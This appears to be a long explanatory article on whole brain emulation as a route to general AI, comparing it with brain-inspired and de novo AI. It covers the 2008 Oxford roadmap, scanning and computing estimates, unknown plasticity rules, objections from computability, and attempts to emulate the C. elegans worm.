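# Whole brain emulation as a route to artificial general intelligence, compared with brain-inspired AI and with AI that draws little on human cognitive science

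## Three approaches to building a general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Three proposed routes to it differ in how much they take from the human brain. Whole brain emulation takes the most, because engineers would scan one brain in detail, turn the scan into a model and run the model on a computer. Brain-inspired AI borrows some principles of the brain's design without copying any particular brain. De novo AI (Latin for "anew") takes little from the brain or from the science of how people think, and depends on algorithms, data and computing power.

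This division follows *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), where Eth drew it up to ask which route would be safest. Eth calls brain-inspired AI "neuromorphic", a word many engineers reserve for computer chips with brain-like circuits. An emulation of a particular person or animal is called an upload.

### What counts as general

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, for systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in almost any kind of operation. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book defined AGI as a machine that could solve varied problems in varied settings and learn to solve new ones. Unlike Gubrud's definition, this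 one did not mention the brain.

Recent definitions of AGI compare a machine's performance with that of human adults. Burnell and colleagues list ten mental faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition, and would rate a machine on each by the share of adults it outperforms. Their ratings would depend on what a system can accomplish, however it does so. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they divide into ten equally weighted abilities.

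A faithful upload of a well-educated adult should meet either standard almost by construction. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as one of their ten abilities, though, so an upload that ran a thousand times slower than its original would lose most of that tenth of the score. Any upload would also need some substitute for eyes and ears to take the tests of sight and hearing.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects definitions of this sort. It argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and that the phrase "cognitive tasks" seems to exclude physical ones such as walking. The paper may well be right about the word "general", but the range of human abilities is still a usable standard for comparing routes, since people who favour very different methods have all aimed at it.

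### Neurons, spikes and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells. It receives inputs along branching fibres, and if enough of them arrive close together, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second that travels down an outgoing fibre. The fibre ends at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear with experience. Neuroscientists call these changes, and related ones inside the neurons, plasticity, which is how a brain learns and remembers.

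A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Researchers make one by cutting a dead brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographing them under an electron microscope. The images show which neurons connect. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) points out that they reveal little about the molecules at each synapse. Those molecules help determine how strongly one neuron drives the next. To learn how often the neurons fire, and in what order, researchers have to record from a living brain.

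Signalling in the brain also involves more than spikes and synapses. Eth lists what the older picture of simple nodes and passive connections leaves out. Neurons compute within their branches and cell bodies. About 200 neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, take part in signalling. Neighbouring fibres influence each other through local electric fields, and glia, the brain's other main class of cells, affect transmission at synapses. Nobody yet knows how much of this a copy could safely omit. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a question that only experiments can settle, by building a model and comparing it with the animal to see what is missing.

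### Emulation and simulation

A machine can match a person's behaviour without matching anything that goes on inside the person. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore distinguish simulation from emulation, following Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever happens in between. An emulation does this by reproducing the original's internal chain of causes at a chosen level of detail.

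One example is a language model, a program that learns the statistical patterns of text, trained on one person's diary. Such a model may pick up the writer's style and opinions well enough to pass for the writer on familiar subjects. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a plausible one. A faithful emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. It would sometimes invent memories too, as people do, but they would be the ones the writer would have invented. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it, because a great many different brains could have produced the same pages.

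Whether a model counts as an emulation depends on the chosen level of detail. A model that reproduces every spike but reduces the chemistry of each synapse to a single number is an emulation at the level of spikes, but at best a simulation of the underlying chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore grade brain models on seven scales, including cell types, plasticity and the fineness of the time steps. The scale for wiring runs from random connections, through statistical rules that biologists have derived from tissue samples, to a complete and verified connectome. They reserve "whole brain" for models that include at least 90 percent of the original's neurons. They also set a minimum that a model must meet to be considered a candidate emulation. Researchers must then measure its faithfulness separately by comparing it with the living animal.

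Even a perfectly faithful upload would leave open whether it is conscious and whether it is the same person as its original. Neither question has to be answered if AGI is defined by performance. An upload that could learn a language and fill in a tax return as well as the person could would qualify. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts how likely it was that some brain simulation could, in principle, have subjective experience. The median answer was 88 percent, compared with 70 percent for machine learning systems, though they warn that their sample probably has too many people who find the idea plausible. On identity, the book chapter *Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) argues that scanning a brain and rebuilding it would not preserve the person, and recommends research on replacing a living brain in very small steps. Identity matters to anyone who wants to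 use emulation as medicine, though an engineer who only wants a general intelligence could ignore it. Carboncopies, an organisation that studies brain emulation, counts a preserved sense of self among the criteria of success for a brain prosthesis.

### What each approach needs most

All three routes need computing hardware. Beyond that they wait on different things.

Whole brain emulation needs enormously detailed data, but its attraction is that nobody has to understand why a brain is intelligent in order to copy one. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as saying that emulation "relies less on theoretical insight and more on technological capability". It still requires specific knowledge of neuroscience, because somebody has to turn a picture of a synapse into numbers that a computer can run. Eth doubts that pictures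 of dead tissue, even together with laboratory experiments on neurons, can supply those numbers. Eth thinks the missing instrument is a nanoscale probe, small enough to sit inside living tissue in large numbers and report what happens within individual synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that automated scanning plus experiments could be enough. Emulation also needs more computing power if its makers do not know which details matter, because the model then has to include them all.

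Designers of brain-inspired AI need a conceptual understanding of the brain, because they can leave out most of its detail only if they know which features are essential. Eth expects them to manage with an incomplete understanding. Where neuroscience can't explain how the brain performs a task, they can use an ordinary algorithm that does the same job differently, which whole brain emulation can't do because it aims for a faithful copy.

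Eth considers sufficiently advanced hardware and AI research each necessary, and together sufficient, for de novo AI. Progress in each also speeds up the other, because faster computers let researchers test more algorithms and better algorithms help to design faster chips. The brain's energy use is not a lower limit for such systems. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, notes that an emulation has to reproduce billions of neural firings, whereas a de novo system might work directly on higher-level representations and use energy only for those. Sandberg expects such systems to use quite different processes, possibly very compressed and fast ones, unless the human way of thinking is the best or the easiest to implement.

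Because the routes have different needs, one can stall while another advances. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) keeps whole brain emulation on its list of routes for this reason, although most current forecasts concern machine learning. It adds that progress in emulation is easier to measure, since scanning resolution and simulation speed can be expressed as numbers. That is true of these inputs, but it is harder to measure how closely the resulting model behaves like the brain it came from.

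### Where the borders blur

Eth concedes that the division into three types is a simplification. A simulation of a generic human brain, rather than a particular person's, falls somewhere between emulation and brain-inspired AI. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* goes further and describes brain-inspired AI as a partial brain emulation, so the two differ in how much of the brain the builders include.

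*Four Paths to AI* (Connell and Livingston, 2007) instead groups researchers by what they think is missing from AI. The first group is looking for a silver bullet, one new mechanism that would complete the existing technology. The second wants the right central organising principle, such as emotion or self-awareness, and expects the rest to follow once it is found. The third relies on emergence, and thinks that known methods will work once they have enough facts, experience or computing speed. The fourth doubts that anyone has the right mechanisms yet and proposes to copy something that already works.

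Connell and Livingston call this last path emulation, but their term covers much more than brain scanning. It includes detailed simulation of neurons, artificial neural networks, robots that learn the way a dog learns from a trainer, and machines that pass through the developmental stages of a child. A modern language model, which is a very large artificial neural network, could fit two of their categories. It could count as emulation because its parts derive distantly from models of neurons, and as emergence because its builders rely on scale. In Eth's scheme it is de novo AI, since its builders need to know very little about brains.

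They also object that someone who copies without a theory cannot tell which details are relevant. Aeroplanes, for example, turned out not to need feathers or flapping wings. This problem is greatest for brain-inspired AI, whose designers must guess whether each feature they borrow is essential. Emulation avoids most of these guesses by copying everything down to some level of detail, though its designers still have to guess which level is sufficient. Designers of de novo AI avoid such guesses entirely, but forgo whatever they could have learned from the brain.

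*Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction to the field last updated in February 2026, makes a finer division. Pei Wang, who leads his own AGI project at Temple University, distinguishes five levels at which a machine might reproduce human intelligence. The most concrete is the structure of the brain. The second is human behaviour, where Wang puts ChatGPT, and the third is the capability to solve particular hard problems, as the Go program AlphaGo did. The fourth is the functions of the mind, such as memory and reasoning. The fifth and most abstract is general principles of rationality, which includes AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent.

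Whole brain emulation would be at the far end of the structural level on Wang's scale, with brain-inspired projects at various points short of it. De novo AI has no single place on the scale because it includes every approach not based on the brain, and these systems have little in common. ChatGPT uses almost nothing from neuroscience but depends heavily on human-written text, while AIXI draws little on either. Wang warns that the best method for reaching one level is usually a poor one for the others, so progress in imitating human behaviour may not help with copying the brain, or vice versa.

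*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposes an algorithm that would invent learning machines and the environments to train them in, much as evolution produced the human mind. The method is hard to place in any of these schemes because it copies the process that made brains rather than a brain itself. Clune argues that it can work because nature has already produced general intelligence once, which is the same argument proponents of emulation make for their approach.

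### The field in 2020

In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) tried to find every active project working towards AGI. They counted 72, with a presence in 37 countries. More than half were at least partly in private companies, and 15 were at least partly in universities. Most were small or medium-sized, and the largest had over 100 times the staff of the smallest.

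Two of the four largest projects were brain simulations: Blue Brain, at the Swiss university EPFL in Lausanne, and the Human Brain Project, a consortium with members in 19 countries. The other two were DeepMind and OpenAI. The smaller projects included brain-inspired work, such as that of the American company Numenta, which models a layer of cells in the cortex, and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative in Tokyo. They also included AIXI and several programs that model human reasoning as psychologists describe it, without reference to neurons.

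The even split at the top should be read with some caution. Henry Markram started both of the brain simulation projects, and they shared a research strategy, so they were hardly independent. Fitzgerald and colleagues also counted brain emulation as a kind of AGI, which not every author does. They left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless a group expressly said it was trying to build AGI. There were too many such groups to survey individually, and they would have dominated the results. The survey is therefore a better record of who said they were trying to build AGI than of where most of the effort in AI was going. Five years later, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even with neighbouring fields included.

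## The 2008 Oxford roadmap and what copying a human brain would take

In May 2007, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University held a two-day workshop on whether engineers could one day copy a human brain into a computer. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom turned the discussion into the 2008 roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*, which they called a first draft and described as largely speculative. They adopted Nick Szabo's rule that designers of theoretical technologies should list the assumptions not yet tested in a laboratory and propose experiments to test them. This makes the roadmap easy to challenge. Zanichelli and colleagues used it as the baseline for their 2025 review of the field.

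### The argument from existing brains

Because brains are physical systems, Sandberg and Bostrom see the open question as whether people can build hardware that does what brains do at an affordable price. The existence of brains supports every route to AGI because it shows that some arrangement of matter can be generally intelligent, but the easiest artificial arrangement may look nothing like a brain.

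The case for copying a brain rests on the claim that engineers need to understand only its parts. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, engineers would need a database of the relevant low-level facts about one brain and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Suppose, for example, that the brain combines an object's colour and shape into one perception by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm. A model with the right neurons and connections would produce that rhythm even if its builders had never heard of this mechanism.

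The argument depends on several assumptions listed in the roadmap. Brain activity must be computable, or any uncomputable aspects must not affect behaviour. Scientists must be able to understand the brain's individual components well enough to model them. There must be some level below which finer detail can be ignored, and people must be able to build a computer that can run a model at that level.

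The roadmap also ranks degrees of success. A complete scan comes near the bottom, followed by a model that shows ordinary brain activity such as sleep and waking. A model with the full range of human behaviour and learning ability ranks higher, then one that is recognisably a particular person, and finally one that is conscious or continues that person's identity. AGI requires only the full range of behaviour and learning, so the copy need not keep any of the original's memories. But a model without memories would have to be educated from infancy, and copying an educated adult's memories would avoid that.

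### Scanning, translating and running

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into three steps. In the scanning step, technicians would preserve a brain chemically or by freezing, cut it up and image every piece. This would destroy the brain, but they chose this method because scanning a living brain in enough detail looked much harder. The scan would miss anything the brain held only as ongoing activity, so they expect the copy not to remember the time just before the procedure. They doubt the loss would go further, because people have recovered from comas and from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity had temporarily stopped.

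The translation step turns images into a model. Software aligns the slices, corrects distortions, traces each neuron, finds the synapses and identifies cell types. It must then estimate how strongly each synapse acts and how readily each neuron fires. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this work needed the most deliberate support. Computers would improve anyway because millions of customers want them, but very few researchers were trying to infer a synapse's properties from an image.

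In the last step, a computer runs the brain model together with a simulated or robotic body and some surroundings. A simulated body might need about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second, and convincing surroundings a few times more. Both need much less computation than the brain model. An emulated person could not go long without a body and surroundings, since people deprived of sensation and movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days.

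The roadmap proposes to try emulation on small invertebrates first, then on mice, larger mammals and finally people. One of its tests is to train an animal, scan it, and see whether the copy has kept the training. Success would be good evidence that all three steps work, because an error in any of them could erase the memory.

### Levels of detail

John Fiala, a workshop participant, drew up a list of levels at which a model could represent the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it and estimated the memory and computing power needed to emulate a human brain at normal speed at each level.

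| Level | What the model represents | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abstract functional modules | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them | 0.00003 | no estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Individual neurons, their spikes and synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Electrical state of each part of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
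| 6 | Level 5 plus concentrations of small molecules | 1 million | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Level 6 plus proteins and gene activity | 10 million | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | Level 7 plus the states of protein complexes | 100 million | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Level 8 plus the location of complexes in the cell | 1 billion | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Every molecule separately | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | no estimate | no estimate |

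In the roadmap's table, going from level 4 to level 5 barely changes the memory needed but multiplies the computing by 10,000. At level 5, the roadmap assumes 10¹⁵ compartments, which are small sections of neurons that each have their own electrical state, with 1,000 operations per compartment per time step and 10,000 steps a second. At level 4, it assumes 10¹⁵ synapses, with ten operations per synapse per time step and 1,000 steps a second. The level 4 figures multiply to 10¹⁹ operations a second, but the roadmap prints 10¹⁸, so the increase may be only a thousandfold.

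In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic, and two thought that the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. Even within levels 4 to 6, the computing power required varies at least a millionfold.

Whole brain emulation depends on scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behaviour does not depend on its small-scale details. A programmer can emulate an old computer by reproducing what happens to its bits, without modelling the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, so nobody can predict the large swirls without following the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom think the brain might have a separation at the synapse, where a simple rule for how the synapse passes on and adjusts signals could replace its chemistry. Another possible separation is between individual molecules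 and their concentrations. They accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no usable separation exists.

The evidence cited in the roadmap does not settle how much detail an emulation needs. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, which is evidence against averaging over groups of neurons (level 3) but doesn't show much about whether molecules must be modeled. The brain also works despite a lot of internal noise, which suggests a model can tolerate errors smaller than the noise, at least if they are random. Small errors that are always in the same direction could still add up.

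### The minimum standard and what researchers can record

Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum on each of their seven scales instead of choosing a single level. A "minimal brain emulation" has a complete connectome with verified synapses and covers the neurons of roughly the whole body. It includes diverse cell types, divides neurons into compartments, and has several interacting neuromodulator systems. Its connections can strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear, and it follows events lasting microseconds or less. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2025 essay that grew out of the same research, gives a looser list: wiring, neural activity, plasticity, some cells other than neurons, and modulators such as hormones. No existing model meets either set of requirements.

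Part of the reason is that nobody can yet record everything such a model has to match. No one has recorded single spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once. Researchers have come closest in zebrafish larvae, whose transparent brains allow about 80 percent coverage. The usual method makes neurons glow when calcium enters them, which happens when they fire. But most such recordings take only 1 to 30 images a second, too few to separate spikes that come close together. Electrodes time spikes to the millisecond but record from at most a few thousand neurons.

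Recording from neurons is much more limited in people. Surgeons have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once from a single probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation. The methods that reach many more neurons in animals need genetic engineering and light, and light scatters too much to show individual cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres, while a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain.

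Chemical signals are harder still to follow. Researchers have working sensors for 12 to 15 neuromodulators and related molecules, out of hundreds.

Maps of structure do not face the same barrier, because dead tissue can be imaged over a long period. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to collect complete maps and recordings from small animals, learn how structure determines activity, and apply what they learn to larger brains. A human emulation would need this knowledge of how structure determines activity, because most of the model's parameters would have to be inferred from images.

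### Imaging a human brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues put the number of synapses between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. The most precise count is 164 trillion, with an uncertainty of 17 percent, but it covers only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The estimates below use 170 trillion synapses for the whole brain.

The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. To trace them and find the synapses, researchers want images made of cubes, called voxels, that are 10 to 20 nanometres wide. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels of the 10-nanometre size. At one byte each, the images would take up about 10²¹ bytes. Zanichelli and colleagues allow two bytes per voxel and estimate 2 to 2.8 × 10²¹ bytes.

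An ordinary light microscope cannot separate objects closer than about 250 nanometres, so most connectomes come from electron microscopes, which illuminate each slice with a beam of electrons. A fast machine with many beams records perhaps 200 million voxels a second, or 6.3 × 10¹⁵ a year. At that rate, imaging a whole human brain would take about 190,000 microscope-years. Asimov Press cites a plan to image one mouse brain with 20 electron microscopes in about five years. A human brain is some 2,700 times larger, so scaling up that plan gives 270,000 microscope-years. The two estimates are close enough to suggest that the order of magnitude is right.

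Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that a light microscope can resolve details that were previously too small. Technicians soak the tissue in chemicals that form a gel throughout it, attach its molecules to the gel, and loosen the tissue. They then add water, which makes the gel expand to as much as about 20 times its original length in each direction and pulls the molecules apart in proportion. If technicians attach glowing antibodies to particular proteins, the microscope can also pick those out, which helps with the chemistry that electron microscopes miss. At twentyfold expansion a human brain would fill nearly ten cubic metres, though laboratories would process it in small blocks.

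The best version that can trace every neuron in a sample took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, one microscope could cover about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years. That is slower than electron microscopy, but the team used a standard microscope that was not built for speed. Faster light microscopes already record 56 times as many voxels a second. Nobody has yet shown that one of them can work with tissue prepared for the finer resolution, but if one did, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years, or 1,600 microscopes running for a decade.

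Tracing the neurons may cost more than imaging them. Software does most of the tracing, but people still have to proofread it, or correct its mistakes. In one sample of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours proofreading each neuron. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working for a year. According to the essay from Asimov Press, Google's tracing system PATHFINDER can proofread 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate, the whole brain would still take about 18 billion hours.

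Voxel size has a particularly large effect on these totals because they scale with the inverse cube of voxel width. Widening the voxels from 10 to 25 nanometres would cut the data almost sixteenfold, but the software might then fail to trace the thinnest fibres. Imaging speed matters about as much, as the 56-fold gain shows. The number of synapses hardly affects the imaging, because the microscopes have to scan the whole volume anyway.

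### Running the model

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing needs of two kinds of model. The simpler one uses point neurons, which have no shape and just add up their inputs. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments and calculates the flow of charged atoms through each compartment's membrane. Its synapses weaken when they run short of transmitter and recover after a period of inactivity.

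In the detailed model, each synapse needs about 8 operations per time step, at 10,000 steps a second. That is 80,000 operations a second per synapse, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ for 170 trillion synapses. The neurons add 3 × 10¹⁷, about 2 percent of the total.

This is about 700 times less than the roadmap's figure for level 5, although both models divide neurons into compartments and describe the electrical state of each one. Most of the difference arises because the roadmap allowed about 10,000 compartments per neuron and the newer model has five. Some researchers think two to five are enough in many situations, but no one has shown this for a whole brain.

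Recalculating a synapse only when a spike reaches it would greatly reduce the computation. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so nearly all of the 10,000 updates process no new spike. If each recalculation took about 100 operations and each synapse received an average of one spike per second, the synapses would need around 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The total for the model would drop about fortyfold, to just over 3 × 10¹⁷, nearly all of it for the neurons. The actual reduction would be smaller, because thousands of processors would have to send each other spikes. The total would then depend mainly on the number of compartments per neuron. With 10,000 instead of five, the same model would need about 6 × 10²⁰ operations a second.

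Memory may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. At 16 bytes per synapse, the model takes up 2.7 × 10¹⁵ bytes. Storing it would take about 34,000 of Nvidia's H100s, processors widely used for AI since 2023 that hold 80 billion bytes each. Running it the simple way would take some 200,000 H100s for the arithmetic alone, and about nine million to read every synapse 10,000 times a second. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive removes most of that memory traffic, and storage then determines the size of the machine. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise name memory and the links between processors as the main hardware problems for large brains.

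In 2026, a large company could easily build a machine with tens of thousands of such processors, and supercomputers have already run cruder networks with as many neurons as a human brain, though far slower than real time. But the model used to calculate the figure of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ does not meet the standard for a minimal brain emulation, because its time steps last 100 microseconds and it has no lasting plasticity. Steps of one microsecond would require 100 times as much arithmetic if the program updated everything at every step.

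### The unknown rules of learning

Simulating lasting plasticity would add relatively little computation, because it happens slowly, though the extra variables for each synapse might double the memory needed. But nobody knows the rules of plasticity well enough to write them down.

A brain changes on several timescales. Neurons respond to their inputs within milliseconds, and synapses weaken and recover over fractions of a second to several seconds. Biologists have good equations for both. Over minutes and hours, synapses change strength more durably, through processes that involve chains of chemical reactions, gene activity and the production of new proteins. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new connections and lose old ones.

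In a common model of the slower changes, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after. Zanichelli and colleagues note that simple versions fail to reproduce what happens when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. More elaborate versions handle such cases by tracking several spikes at once or the calcium entering the cell. Researchers fitted these rules mostly to artificial patterns of stimulation in the laboratory, and it is unclear how well they hold for natural activity, or for a brain during sleep, under stress or on drugs. Benzodiazepines, for example, impair the formation of new memories but leave people able to talk and reason.

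Destructive scanning cannot supply the missing rules. To learn how a synapse changes over a day, researchers have to measure the same synapse twice, but a scan that cuts up the brain allows only one measurement. Scanning a second brain the next day does not help much, since a mammal's synapses have no exact counterparts in another animal. With microscopes, researchers can watch the same connections grow or shrink in a living mouse, but only near the brain's surface, and the images show few of the molecules involved.

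Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in a controlled way, and preserve different dishes after different lengths of time. This would show how a type of neuron changes on average in a given situation. The cost depends on how many combinations of cell type, input and chemical surroundings matter, and nobody knows that number. If each measurement cost $100, a million would cost $100 million and a hundred million would cost $10 billion. Neurons in a dish also lack the natural inputs and hormones of a living brain. Calculating the rules from physics is even further off, because simulations that follow every atom usually cover at most a few microseconds.

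The rules are probably much the same from person to person, with some genetic variation, while most of what makes each person different is in their wiring. If so, researchers would have to work out the rules only once, but they would have to scan each brain separately.

Without the brain's learning rules, an emulation might behave correctly for seconds or minutes but then fail to remember recent events. It could not learn a new job, so it would not be an AGI. An engineer who only wanted an AGI could substitute another learning rule that worked, whether or not people learn that way. The result would be closer to brain-inspired AI than to emulation, and the new rule might not suit the scanned network. Even the simplest biological rules need extra terms to keep synapses from strengthening without limit.

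### The objection that the mind is not computable

Some critics think whole brain emulation would fail because the brain does something no computer can do. The best-known argument comes from the physicist Roger Penrose. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their thinking cannot consist of following an algorithm. He therefore looked for uncomputable physics in the brain, and later worked with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff on the idea that it occurs in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells.

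The usual reply to the argument from Gödel is that it assumes too much about mathematicians. Gödel's theorem lets someone conclude that the unprovable statement is true only if the rules are consistent. People make mistakes, and nobody can show that the rules behind their own reasoning are consistent. A computer program could also make mistakes and be unable to show that its own rules are consistent.

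Sandberg and Bostrom find no evidence that quantum effects matter in the brain beyond ordinary chemistry. Estimates suggest that the quantum states in question would survive for at most 10⁻¹³ seconds, one ten-billionth the length of a neural spike. Supporters of quantum theories of mind reply that some mechanism may protect these states. Even if they are right, a quantum brain could still be computable, because standard quantum computers can solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers but cannot solve any that an ordinary computer could never solve. If each microtubule stored one quantum bit, an emulation might need a quantum computer with 10¹⁶ quantum bits, which would be far too expensive today but possible in principle.

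A related worry is that brains work with continuous quantities and computers with digits. In theory, a machine that used continuous quantities with unlimited precision could compute things that no digital computer can. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that noise in the brain drowns out the fine detail. They put typical electrical fluctuations at around a millivolt and background noise at tens of microvolts. Seven binary digits divide a millivolt into steps of about 8 microvolts, which is finer than the noise. Small rounding errors might still grow until the copy did something different from the original. But the original would also act differently if it lived through the same day twice with different noise, and the copy only has to stay within that range of variation.

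The objection could still be right, since nobody has proved that all physics is computable. It would also apply to de novo AI if general intelligence depended on uncomputable physics. No known human ability requires uncomputable physics.

### The objection that copying requires understanding

Connell and Livingston's objection to copying a brain without a theory of how it works is especially strong when the scan destroys the brain. A programmer emulating an old computer knows that only the bits matter, because people designed it that way. We have no such specification for the brain, and if the scan misses something essential, the original will no longer be there to scan again when the mistake is discovered.

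Debugging is harder still. If the finished model fell silent or had a seizure, the cause might be a stain that missed one kind of receptor, a tracing error, a wrong rule or badly estimated synapses. Even a model that matched the original's activity could have such faults. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that different circuits can produce identical patterns of activity, so even extensive recordings may fit many sets of model parameters. They want experimenters to switch individual neurons on and off and see how others respond, which narrows the possibilities much faster than recording alone.

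Sandberg and Bostrom concede part of this. They accept that emulation requires some functional understanding, both to recognise which data are relevant and to test the results. They propose finding the errors in small systems where the right answer is known. Researchers could generate an artificial network on a computer, produce fake slices of it, and check whether their software recovers the original. They could emulate a retina, whose inputs and outputs are fairly well understood. They could also build the most detailed model possible of a small circuit, then simplify it step by step until its behaviour changes, to learn which details it needs.

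This is a good reply for small systems, and the approach would not require a theory of intelligence. It does require a good theory of the parts, including how they learn, so it reduces the knowledge needed by less than the original claim suggests. The approach also has to work for a brain that nobody can record in full. Human neurons may differ from those of a mouse in ways that matter, and the experiments that would reveal this, such as switching chosen neurons on and off with light, are not available in living people. The builders of a human emulation could test it by talking to it, but they could not work out from a wrong answer which synapse to fix.

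## The nematode worm, mapped since 1986 and still not emulated

Researchers can do some experiments on the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* that nobody can do on a human brain, such as stimulating one chosen neuron and watching all the others. The worm is transparent, about a millimetre long, and has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a wiring diagram of its nervous system, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells).

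The diagram took 15 years to make. White's team had a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, but it was not powerful enough for the job, so they traced the neurons by hand on printed micrographs with coloured pens. They pieced the diagram together from several worms, and *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) notes a major gap in its coverage of the nerve cord along the belly. Later teams largely filled the gap, and researchers now have about ten more connectomes from individual worms.

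Two of the roadmap's three steps are therefore easy in the worm, because the scan exists and an ordinary home computer can run the model. Only the translation from map to working model remains, which makes the worm the standard test of whether a connectome is enough to build one. Each neuron also has a name, because it has a recognisable counterpart in nearly every other worm. Researchers can measure one neuron in one animal and its neighbour in the next, then combine the results, which they can't do with a mouse's cortex. The worm also does enough to make the test worthwhile, since it crawls, reverses, follows gradients of salt and temperature, sleeps, and learns which smells go with food.

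### What the diagram leaves out

Electron micrographs usually do not show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. Researchers can guess from the genes each cell has switched on, but the guess can be wrong. The neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with the transmitter glutamate, yet it excites AIY by releasing a peptide, a small protein-like molecule. The strength of a connection between neurons is also uncertain. Modellers usually estimate it from the number or size of the synapses, but the true relation is probably non-linear, according to the review *Connectomes* (2026).

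Many signals bypass synapses. Neurons release peptides that drift through the body and act on any cell with the right receptor. Biologists have identified 461 matching pairs of peptide and receptor in the worm. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, the average neuron had more peptide links than synaptic ones in a 2023 map of this "wireless" network. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that included peptide signals.

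The wiring diagram also omits the state of each cell. Most of the worm's neurons are thought not to spike. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, in a way that depends on which ion channels (pores for charged atoms) each cell has and how many. Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, recorded neurons in moving worms and found that some of them change which aspect of behaviour they encode when the animal's state changes, which can happen without any rewiring.

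Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in as many as 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections, so no single connectome describes every worm exactly. Nobody yet knows how much this variation matters to a simulation.

### Models that crawl

OpenWorm, an open-source collaboration launched in 2011, is the best-known attempt to build the whole animal in software. In *OpenWorm*, Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) describe a model made of interchangeable modules, so that anyone can replace one part when better data arrive. One module simulates the neurons and another the soft body moving through fluid. The neurons can range from simple point neurons to detailed cells with many compartments.

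The project had a connectome but very few of the other measurements it needed. Electrical recordings existed for only a small share of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers borrowed values from related channels in other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version the project described in 2018, the neurons drove the body and received no signals back, so the worm could not sense its own movements or respond to a smell.

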